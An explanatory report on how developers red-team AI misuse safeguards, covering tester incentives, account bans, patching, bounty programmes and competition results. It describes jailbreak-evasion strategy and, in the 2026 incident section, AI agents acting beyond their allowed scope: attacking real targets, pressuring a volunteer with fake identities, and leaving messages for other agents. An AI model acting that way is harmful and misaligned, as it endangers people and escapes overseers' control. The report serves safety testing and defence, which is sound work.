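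*Dividing the task* helps when the work is too long for one team, but it may not help with evasion. The gang needed 100 hours to get past the safeguards and 40 hours to do the work. Suppose the developer splits the work among five teams with 30 hours each. Together they have 150 hours, more than the gang needed, and each team has only eight hours of work to do. But if each team needs 100 hours to find its own way past the safeguards, all five will run out of time before they start the work. The developer could let the teams share what they find, or use one long-running team to measure how long evasion takes and give the rest of the task to the others.

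*Fuller information* is often the cheapest remedy. Besides telling the red team what an attacker could learn, developers should state explicitly where the team lacks full information about the safeguards' design, according to the institute. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a developer that plans to publish a description of its safeguards at launch but doesn't show it to the testers beforehand, which would give real adversaries an advantage over the testers. Testers can be at a similar disadvantage if they don't know about existing jailbreaks.

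*Waiving terms of service and legal liability* removes a restriction that criminals ignore anyway. Without a waiver, a tester may avoid the most promising approach for fear of losing an account or facing a lawsuit. But the waiver can't make crimes legal, so a red team still can't use a stolen identity to open new accounts after a ban, as a criminal might. Clymer and colleagues would have experts estimate how much such illegal methods would help and adjust the result accordingly.

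Some gaps will remain, and the institute asks only that developers provide adequate resources "to the extent possible". In the draft, it also asks them to account for any remaining gap when they interpret capability evaluations. The instruction would be just as useful for red-team results, but the institute doesn't repeat it there.

### Incentives and independence

A red team with every resource it needs may still not try very hard. Clymer and colleagues, who drew much of their advice on red teams from *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, gave several reasons. Testers who work for the developer or own shares in it may not want to delay a release. Others may get bored after weeks of refusals and stop looking for new approaches. If the team fails to break a safeguard because it didn't try hard enough, outsiders see the same result as if the safeguard were strong.

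Clymer and colleagues' remedy is to pay red teamers for success. Contractors receive a flat wage and a bonus that depends on how much they add to the estimated risk, while members of the public in a bounty programme earn money only for requests they get answered. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the others. That policy keeps people working, but it could push out someone whose unusual approach takes longer to succeed, and Clymer and colleagues also wanted a diverse team to explore many strategies. A developer would need to give people enough time before judging them.

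The bonus has to reward testers for behaving like a real adversary. If it depends only on the number of answers, testers have no reason to be discreet and may send thousands of obviously suspicious requests. A criminal who did that would soon lose the account. Clymer and colleagues would therefore reward testers for avoiding monitoring as well as refusals, and penalise them for actions that would have led to a ban.

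Independence is harder to arrange than a bonus, because the developer usually chooses and pays the team. Ee and colleagues argued that outside testers need enough authority to decide the scope and methods of their tests. They also wanted standards on who selects the testers, how they are paid, and who receives which results, and ideally a separate body to hold the testers to account. They recognised that asking developers to provide the time, money and computing power could conflict with independence, and suggested that governments might pay for some of it.

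A developer's own staff know the safeguards best and can start immediately, but they also have the most reason to want the release to go ahead. Having insiders explain the system while outsiders decide what to attack and write up the result would keep much of the insiders' knowledge and the outsiders' independence.

Developers can also spoil a test by training the safeguards on the team's queries. Suppose a team finds four ways past a classifier, the developer trains the classifier to block them, and the same team tries again and fails. The classifier may have learned to recognise this team's habits and still miss an approach that another attacker would try first. Clymer and colleagues prohibited such training, with one exception. The developer in their example may update its safeguards against newly discovered jailbreaks during the test, because it does so regularly after release and a misuser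 would face those updates too.

### Are the testers better than the actor?

All of this supports one claim in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. Individual members of the red team are, on average, more competent than individual novices who would misuse the model, and they have competitive resources and good incentives. The developer in their example offers the following evidence:

- It hired the contractors for their technical credentials in defeating safeguards.
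- It pays them large sums for success, on terms that match the threat.
- They have no competing incentive, such as shares in the company.
- They have at least the resources and information that a novice would have.
- It does not train the safeguards on their queries, apart from the regular updates.

This is reasonable evidence that the developer set up the test properly, but none of it directly compares testers with novices. To make that comparison, the developer could have novices attempt the same harmless requests and check that the professionals got further in the same time. For uplift studies, the institute recommended assessing participants' skill with preliminary tests instead of relying on what they say about themselves, and the same precaution would make sense here.

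Even if testers are much better than novices on average, the most talented of a thousand novices may be better than anyone on the team. The institute warned that the best performers in an uplift study may pose a significant risk even when the average improvement looks modest. Clymer and colleagues reduce this problem by recording a separate curve for each tester, showing how many requests that person got answered over time, so the developer can examine the fastest tester as well as the average one. But if the team has only ten members, the developer can learn little from their curves about the most talented novice in a thousand.

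### A small team and a large public

The main objection to red-team tests is that a few dozen people working for some weeks can't match everyone who will use the model after release. The public is larger, has more time and shares its discoveries. Clymer and colleagues acknowledged that people who intend no harm may find and publish jailbreaks, which novices can then use.

Even if testers are much more skilled than the public, their skill may not make up for their smaller numbers. Suppose each of 30 testers has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak during the test, and each of 10,000 members of the public has a 0.1% chance. If everyone searches independently, the chance that at least one tester succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. For the public, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. People tend to try similar ideas, so the real difference would be smaller, but someone could still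 publish a jailbreak within weeks of a test that found none.

The institute made a similar point about capability evaluations in cybersecurity, which have the same problem as safeguard tests. It wrote that evaluators with limited time can't realistically recreate the experiments of a whole community after release, and that better methods are needed for estimating how much difference this makes.

One response is to recruit members of the public through bounties. These bring in more people and more varied approaches, but only from those who want the reward and are willing to report what they find. The National Cyber Security Centre, a British government body, and the UK AI Security Institute have cautioned that a public disclosure programme doesn't automatically make a model safer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They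 considered it an open question what incentives participants need.

Another approach is to keep testing after release. Clymer and colleagues would let the red team work for months, search the internet for new jailbreaks, and buy them on black markets with the money a novice would have. The testers could then also use jailbreaks that the public discovers. This works only if the developer can respond before someone causes harm. In a simulation with example figures, risk passed the acceptable threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a response within one month would have been soon enough. Clymer and colleagues noted that a month would be too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days. Continued testing also can't detect a jailbreak that its discoverer keeps private.

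A developer can also leave a margin of safety, for example by requiring safeguards to withstand twice as many hours of effort as it thinks a novice would spend. This helps if the testers were somewhat less skilled than the developer believed. It helps much less against a published jailbreak, which might reduce the time needed to evade the safeguards from 200 hours to one. The developer needs continuing tests and a plan for restricting access to deal with that possibility, however large the margin was at launch.

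### When both sides have AI assistants

Capable AI assistants make it harder to compare people by skill alone. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues defined the novice by experience and money, and allowed testers to use other AI models. If an assistant can supply some of the skill needed to get past safeguards, a person with no experience may become a much stronger adversary without spending much.

Access to an assistant doesn't automatically make someone an expert. In the trial that Hong and colleagues reported in 2026, novices with mid-2025 models were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than novices without them. But that result gives little reassurance about defeating safeguards, which is done on a computer, where an assistant can do more of the work itself and quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. Newer assistants may also help more with both laboratory work and defeating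 safeguards.

Access to an assistant could greatly change a test's result. Suppose a specialist takes 20 hours to get past a safeguard and a novice takes 200, but with the same assistant the specialist takes 10 hours and the novice takes 20. A developer that tested only unaided specialists would report 20 hours and believe that novices needed 200, when a novice with the assistant would also need only 20. The relevant comparison is between testers and misusers who both have assistants.

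A developer could measure this effect directly by applying Vaccaro and colleagues' uplift ratio to red-teaming. The developer would give an assistant to half of a group of novices and compare how many harmless stand-in requests each half gets past the safeguards. The result would indicate whether the old assumption about novices still holds for current assistants.

Testers may need more than a subscription to use an AI assistant, because its terms of service may prohibit the work and the assistant may refuse to help. A developer can waive its own terms but not another company's. Computing power matters more when software does much of the searching. Ee and colleagues cited research that treats computing power as an advantage of internal red teams over adversaries, because commercial services often limit how fast outside users can send requests. Developers can lift those limits for outside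 testers.

A test with this year's assistants may not stay valid for long. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts new agent frameworks, software that lets a model carry out multi-step tasks, among the outside developments that can change what users can get from a model. A developer whose safety argument depends on an adversary's limited skill should therefore repeat the comparison when much better assistants appear, even if its own model and safeguards haven't changed.

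## Testing the system as it is deployed

In September 2026, Anthropic released the same model under two levels of safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general customers, has the stricter safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.1 has fewer restrictions and was available only to approved partners, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. If a well-matched red team fails to misuse Fable 5.1, Anthropic learns very little about what that team could have done with Mythos 5.1. Success with Mythos 5.1 also doesn't show that an ordinary customer could do the same with Fable 5.1.

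A red-team result therefore applies only to the model and everything around it at the time of the test. Whether a threat actor could misuse Mythos 5.1 depends a lot on whether they could pass Anthropic's vetting or take over a partner's account. A red team that starts with a partner's account doesn't test either. Kelly reported that Anthropic didn't give Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) before release, so outsiders had little chance to check.

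| Part of the configuration | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Interface | A chat app may have filters that the programming interface lacks |
| Tools | A model that can run code or browse the web can carry out steps that a chatbot can only describe |
| Classifiers | A stricter setting raises the evasion cost but also blocks more honest customers |
| Monitoring | Reviewers may notice misuse, but sometimes only after the user has the answer |
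| Account bans | A misuser who is careless has to keep finding new accounts |
| Identity checks | These determine how hard it is to come back after a ban |
| Patching | A jailbreak that worked on Monday may fail on Tuesday |

A developer can change any of these without changing the model. It can also change the model after release. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) lists new tools, further training and a longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) as reasons to test again.

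### The bare model, the safeguarded model and the product

The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended testing the bare model, the safeguarded model and a downstream product, and the three tests can give quite different results. Suppose a red team standing in for the criminal gang takes over the practice network in 40 hours with the bare model and 140 hours with the safeguarded one, so the safeguards add 100 hours. Another company then builds the model into a coding assistant. Its customers often ask about security flaws for legitimate reasons, so the developer agrees to loosen the classifiers. The red team needs 95 hours with the coding assistant.

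A developer that tested only its own chat app would believe that the gang needed 140 hours, even though the gang could subscribe to the coding assistant instead.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute noted that companies further down the supply chain can affect misuse risk through their design decisions and choice of customers and uses. It suggested that they start from the information the original developer shares. The developer therefore has to tell them which configuration it tested, so that they know when their own product differs too much from it.

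### The lowest level of access that works

Under Practice 4.2, developers should find the lowest level of access at which the red team succeeds. That level matters most because the largest number of people have it.

A developer might have the red team test four levels of access: the chat app, the programming interface, further training on the customer's own data, and a copy of the model's parameters. If the team fails to get past the safeguards at the first two levels but succeeds at the third, the developer could leave the first two open to everyone and offer further training only to vetted customers. If the team succeeds with the chat app, vetting customers for the other levels won't stop a misuser.

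A red team may save time by starting with the most access, since a team that fails there will usually fail with less. But more access doesn't always make a task easier. The chat app may come with a web browser that the plain programming interface lacks, which could make it the easier route for some tasks. Someone who has the model's parameters runs it on their own computers, where the developer's classifiers and bans don't apply. A success at that level is a reason to protect the parameters from theft, but it doesn't show whether the classifiers work.

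### Why test the safeguards together?

Wang and colleagues at Scale AI argued that red-teaming research should move from single models to whole systems. A model in a product poses new threats, but its developer also has defences that are missing when the model is tested alone, such as detecting and banning malicious users. They also wanted red teams to test against clear product safety specifications before abstract ethical principles. This fits the first of the five British steps, in which the developer states what its safeguards must achieve.

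Developers also have reason to test safeguards together because the same requests may get past more than one of them. Suppose the model's trained refusals let through 10% of harmful requests, and a classifier tested separately lets through 5%. If the two fail independently, only 0.5% of harmful requests get past both. But the same rewording may fool both, in which case up to 5% get through. A developer who tests each safeguard separately can't tell which figure is closer.

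Red teams also need to test long conversations, because customers can hold them. A model may answer safely at first and give harmful information after the user has gradually changed the context. Anthropic argued in a research paper of 13 November 2026 that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how models behave in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

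Testing single components is still useful because it takes fewer resources than testing the whole system and shows which safeguard to repair. But a developer who wants to claim that its safeguards would stop a well-resourced misuser also needs to test the whole system.

### When bans end the test too early

Account bans are part of the deployed system, so a fully realistic test would include banning the testers. Clymer and colleagues pointed out that a red team whose members keep losing their accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks and produces more volatile results.

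Banning testers' accounts can greatly reduce the data a test produces. Suppose testers need an average of 200 hours of searching to find a particular jailbreak. Ten testers with one account each, all banned after three hours, search for a total of 30 hours and have about a 14% chance of finding it. If the developer lets each of them work for 100 hours, the chance rises above 99%. Enforcing bans makes the test more realistic but gives it low *statistical power*, meaning that it will probably miss a weakness that exists. The developer might then conclude that no jailbreak exists, and a patient adversary with a supply of new accounts would find it later.

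Clymer and colleagues solve this by testing bans separately. Their method has four steps:

1. In the *ban evaluation*, a separate red team looks for ways around the identity checks, to find out how long a banned user would need to get back in, with experts estimating the effect of illegal methods. The result depends on the identity checks and not on the model, so the developer needs to do this only once for a given set of checks, and may be able to use existing studies.
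2. In the *main evaluation*, the other safeguards run as usual, but the developer doesn't ban anyone. It tells testers when it would have banned them.
3. For each of these would-be bans, the developer adds the time from the ban evaluation to the tester's score and reduces the tester's pay.
4. The developer uses the adjusted times to estimate the evasion cost for each tester.

Here are invented results for two testers who get the same requests answered.

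| Tester | Hours worked | Would-be bans | Total if a new account takes 2 hours | Total if a new account takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 30 | 10 | 50 | 150 |
| Careful | 70 | 1 | 72 | 82 |

If new accounts are easy to get, the gang should be hasty, and the safeguards add 50 hours to its work. If accounts are hard to get, the gang should be careful, and the safeguards add 82 hours. Testers can choose sensibly between the two approaches only if they know how much time a ban would lose them, which is a good reason to run the ban evaluation first. The table also shows how much the result depends on the time needed to get a new account. If experts estimate 12 hours when a criminal with a stolen identity needs two, the developer will overstate the time the safeguards add for a hasty tester threefold.

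In other respects, the method probably understates the effect of bans. It adds the same delay for every ban, although the tenth new account may be much harder to get than the first because the developer has learned what to look for. In the Clymer and colleagues example, the developer also reports the worst users to the authorities after a human has reviewed their records. An arrest would delay a user by far more than the 12 hours the method counts for a ban. These errors make the safeguards look weaker than they are, which is safer than making them look stronger.

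#### Patching

The developer in this example also updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours by training them on jailbreaks that the classifiers have detected, that people have reported online, or that someone has submitted for a bounty. Clymer and colleagues suggested that a developer could also evaluate this patching separately. Their safety case allows the safeguards in the main evaluation to be weaker than the deployed ones, but not stronger.

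The developer must patch at least as often after release as it did during the test. Suppose a jailbreak would give the gang everything it needs after three days of use. With daily patches during the test, the red team may lose the jailbreak before it finishes. If the developer then patches only weekly after launch, the gang has time to finish, and the test overstated how strong the safeguards are. Patching less often in the test than after launch makes the safeguards look weaker than they are.

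The schedule isn't enough, because a developer can patch only the jailbreaks it has noticed. During a test, the developer knows who the attackers are and may find their jailbreaks within hours, while a real misuser can hide among millions of customers. A fair separate test would measure how long a jailbreak keeps working after its first use, including the time before the developer notices it.

### The 2026 incident at the UK institute

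Giving a test realistic tools can be dangerous, unlike imposing realistic bans. In July 2026, AISI was testing whether AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own) could solve a security challenge on a simulated network. It gave the agents access to the live internet, because a capable human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The tests were meant to measure the most that the models could do, not to test safeguards.

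On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Within about an hour they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

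In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

AISI gave several reasons for what happened:

- Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone.
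- The monitoring was general security monitoring, which nobody had designed to watch the tests as they ran.
- In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct.

AISI couldn't say how far the agents understood that their actions were real.

Live access also made the test a less reliable measurement. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Because later runs had help that earlier ones didn't, the 122 runs were not independent repetitions of the same test.

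AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had made the three changes it promised in August and could resume most testing that week. AISI had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests while they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work, some of which is unfinished. The August plan requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, and to check that an agent can solve the task by the intended route.

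Other organisations have set or recommended similar rules. According to Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, Anthropic has since August required outside groups that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to use isolated systems with no internet access by default. The groups must also monitor the models throughout. In October, three American agencies recommended limiting agents to an approved list of network destinations, reached through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

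### What this implies for safeguard tests

The incident matters a great deal for tests in which the model has tools, but little for tests in which people ask a chatbot questions about biology, since the chatbot can't act on anything. A safeguard test starts with the classifiers on, but a red team that gets past them has a capable agent with tools and little to restrain it, much as AISI had. The bare-model test in Practice 4.2 starts in that position.

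Containment must therefore work even if every safeguard under test fails. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026 for organisations that test the cyber abilities of AI, cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Red teams that use AI agents to search for jailbreaks must also contain those agents. The Vanguard USA reported that the American agencies advised using AI systems as red-teamers only where out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems.

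Containment makes the test less realistic and usually harder for the red team. On a sealed network, the team can't download any program it likes, as the gang can. If the team fails, the lack of internet access may be the reason, so the test breaks the rule that a proxy must be at least as easy as the real goal. The developer can partly make up for this by installing the tools an attacker would download or by simulating outside services. In September, AISI used simulations to test whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would carry out unsanctioned *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install. It found that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

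Simulations can also mislead testers, because the model may recognise them. In an experiment that UK AISI described in April 2026, an agent worked out that it was inside a sealed-off test, partly from its knowledge of the institute's work. A model that detects a test might refuse requests it would answer for a customer, making the safeguards look stronger than they are. For this reason, the safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes a separate claim that the model behaves the same way in the test as in deployment.

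Monitors that halt a test create the same problem as real bans. Anthropic now uses a classifier that stops a test when a model tries to escape. A real attacker's agent would carry on, so the developer can't count a halted run as a success for the safeguards. It also can't let the run continue, though it can do so after a would-be ban. The best it can do is report halted runs separately and, if there are many, repeat the test with a better simulation.

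Finally, testers may be wrong about which configuration they are using. In one test of an OpenAI model by the security company Irregular, the instructions said there was no internet access, but there was. The target's made-up name matched that of a real website, which the model attacked. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on this and similar cases, recommends that every evaluation leave a record of the version and configuration that ran. If someone discovers a fault in the test environment months later, the developer can use that record to work out which results to discard.

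## Bounties and open competitions

In a *bounty*, a developer offers money to outsiders who can defeat its safeguards. Anthropic has published results from several bounties that tested its *constitutional classifiers*, which it trains on examples that a model writes from a list of rules about what to allow and what to block. In the first version, one classifier read the user's input, and another read the model's answer as it appeared and could cut it off. The results of the first two exercises, both published in early 2025, seem to contradict each other. Nobody fully beat the classifiers in two months of the first exercise, but somebody did within a week in the second.

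### The invited bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported the first exercise, which Anthropic ran through HackerOne, a company that manages bounty programmes. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. They ranged from newcomers to university professors and professional red-teamers. Only 183 were active, meaning that they made at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

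Participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the average answer from a version of the model without safeguards. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions the report answered, and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it worked for all ten. It described the system's design to participants. For most of the programme, it also told them which answers had passed and then let them resubmit once. It paid out $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work.

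None of the 113 reports met the standard for all ten questions, though nine met it for more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unsafeguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining reports. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. If Anthropic had chosen ten questions as easy as that one, somebody might well have won the full prize.

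Many of the highest scores came more from weaknesses in the grading than in the classifiers, so those answers were probably less useful to an adversary than they looked. Sharma and colleagues didn't count one apparent universal jailbreak because it resulted from an implementation error that let through up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) after a classifier had flagged the answer. That is fair if the aim is to find out whether the classifiers recognise harmful text, but a test of the classifiers alone would have missed the error, and customers of a product with the same error could have got the answers.

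The classifiers in this bounty were also too strict for a product, refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a more usable version to block questions about chemical weapons. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the bounty's participants never attacked this version, so as of January 2025 only the stricter one had withstood thousands of hours of human effort.

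Sharma and colleagues also used the best participant's success rate to estimate a misuser's chance of completing a project with many steps. Their model, which they called illustrative, assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of getting only partial information. If partial information were worthless, the chance of getting through ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the misuser gets one try at each, but a real misuser could return to a difficult step for weeks.

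### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by constitutional classifiers. According to Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. The post's chart also gives 339 as the number of people who passed the first question, so the total may leave out anyone who passed none.

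Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days after the competition began, Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. For five days nobody passed all eight, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

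The demonstration was easier than real misuse in two ways. Software graded each answer immediately, whereas a misuser would have to act on an answer to find out whether it was good. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. With real customers, it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fixed the weaknesses those people found. The questions and the feedback both differed from those in the invited bounty, so it is unclear from the two results which change let somebody win.

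The grader made mistakes too. It was a Claude model, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome with a better grader. But with only four winners, a few errors could have changed the result, so Anthropic regraded the work of two people who had passed seven questions.

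### Four later systems

Anthropic announced its next bounty in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated system protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The announcement has no results, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later reported on four systems, the oldest of which protected the same model.

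Participants again had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues called a jailbreak a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unsafeguarded model's answers.

| System and model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, answered all eight | Reported hours to find | Customer traffic refused |
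|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 on average, for the 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange, Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100, for the 1 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a better one, Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 on average, for the 5 | 0.036% |
| The final version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30, for the 1 | 0.050% |

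These results resolve the problem with the first bounty. The final system refused one query in 2,000 during a month-long trial on real traffic. People attacked the same system for an estimated 1,736 hours without getting adequate answers to all eight questions.

The ranking of the four systems is less certain. If the final system had been no stronger than the oldest, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This assumes the finds were independent, which they may not have been, since one person can report several. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four questions, and gave participants the old ones with their grading rubrics as practice. A higher reward should make a system look weaker, so it probably didn't make the newer systems look stronger,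 but it makes the figures hard to compare.

The bounty for the third system found no universal jailbreak, but experts working outside it found several. Cunningham and colleagues report this in a footnote and say it took substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's participants had submitted 569,000 queries, so the experts apparently had skills or tools that the bounty hadn't attracted.

A successful jailbreak can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 and tested it on graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An adversary who gets past the classifiers may therefore effectively be using a much weaker model. The group warned that other jailbreaks might preserve more of the model's ability.

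### Anthropic's current programmes

Anthropic now runs a permanent bounty for universal jailbreaks. Accepted applicants get free access to a model with the latest classifiers and a set of harmful biological questions, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. The programme's page lists no outcomes.

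SecurityWeek reported that outsiders spent over 1,000 hours in a bounty on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, without finding a universal jailbreak. A researcher nevertheless claimed to have got past its safeguards. According to Kovacs, also writing for SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the researcher's examples hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The claim that some examples came from elsewhere is plausible, because Fable 5 routes sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product, and the two sides hadn't agreed on what counted as a successful break.

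That gap became more important when the US government imposed export controls on the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended access for all users on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic believed the episode had shown there was no consistent way to assess jailbreaks, and that the company was developing a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

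In a later post, Anthropic published a draft of the 0-to-4 scale for cyber jailbreaks. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 overall. For example, a jailbreak that got a model to reveal the Log4Shell flaw, a serious weakness in widely used software, would have helped attackers a lot in December 2021, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects that flaw.

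The same post announced a HackerOne programme where security researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. The post doesn't mention a reward, set task or outcome, so this programme can't yet be used as evidence about the safeguards.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has announced bounties for universal jailbreaks since July 2025, all of them about biological risk. The first was OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), and later ones followed its format. Participants had to find a single prompt that would make ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks, answer ten questions from the start of a new conversation. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first to succeed and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts. It admitted people it had vetted, with experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk, and required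 them to keep everything confidential.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same rewards but also required that the prompt not trigger moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the reward.

| Announced | Product | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
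| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, a coding application | 5 | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models, with GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Not stated | $50,000 |

None of these announcements reports how many people took part, how many hours they worked, or whether anybody won. OpenAI may have doubled the reward because nobody had claimed it, or because jailbreaking a more capable model would be more serious. For outsiders, the programmes are evidence that OpenAI looks for jailbreaks, but not that its safeguards withstand them.

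### Many easy goals or one hard goal

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with the UK AI Security Institute. Participants competed for money to make AI agents break their rules. The goals included getting agents to produce malicious code, misinformation and violent or unlawful content, and getting a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts across 22 models, and over 62,000 succeeded.

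About 3.4% of attempts in the Gray Swan competition succeeded, whereas the final system in Cunningham and colleagues' study had one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, or about 0.0005%. This nearly 7,000-fold difference is weak evidence of which safeguards are better. A Gray Swan participant succeeded by causing one violation, while an Anthropic participant had to use one jailbreak to get detailed answers to at least six difficult questions. Anthropic's classifiers also covered a narrow group of subjects, which makes it easier to be strict without annoying customers.

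The two designs are useful for different purposes. With 62,000 successes, researchers can compare models, see which kinds of rule fail most often, and build new benchmarks from the submissions, as Gray Swan did. They can't do any of this reliably with one success. But a developer concerned about a well-resourced misuser needs to know whether someone could get a model's help through every stage of a weapons project, and many small violations don't reveal that. The 62,000 successes may also represent fewer than 62,000 weaknesses, since participants on a public platform may use the same approach many times.

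Even so, a goal can be too hard. After Anthropic's first bounty, the software developer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak working on only some of the ten questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues had reported and paid for such partial successes. They focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice needs reliable, detailed help with most steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong. That is a good reason to require answers to most of the questions, but a weaker reason to require a single jailbreak to produce them all.

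A real misuser can use a different jailbreak for each question, so requiring one prompt that works on every question makes the test harder than the misuse. That means it isn't a valid proxy under the U.S. AI Safety Institute's rule. OpenAI's $10,000 prize for several prompts partly corrected this, but the terms for GPT-5.5 list only smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion. Sharma and colleagues' method of adding up each participant's best answers is better, though it doesn't show what several participants could have done by sharing their findings.

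### Whom prizes attract

Most people who enter a bounty earn very little. Anthropic's first bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour of work, and the public demonstration paid about $15. OpenAI paid its GPT-4 experts about $100 an hour whether or not they succeeded. Bounties therefore buy a lot of varied effort cheaply, but they give specialists little reason to take part unless they enjoy the challenge or want the recognition.

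Suppose a specialist who normally charges $100 an hour thinks she has a 5% chance of winning a $35,000 prize. The chance is worth $1,750 to her, or about 17 hours of work. The person who found the one high-risk vulnerability in Cunningham and colleagues' final system reported spending 30 hours on it. On those figures, the specialist would stop well before 30 hours.

The confidentiality rules and vetting also exclude some people. Anyone who wants to publish their work, or who already makes money from a private jailbreak, has little reason to apply. But the confidentiality rules help stop working jailbreaks from spreading.

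How large the reward needs to be depends on the threat actor. The novice Clymer and colleagues describe has less than $30,000, so they couldn't match OpenAI's $50,000 prize for a jailbreak. Criminals who expect to make millions from computer break-ins could easily offer more, and a state might spend more still. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said that adversaries who could profit from cyberattacks would be motivated to get around its safeguards.

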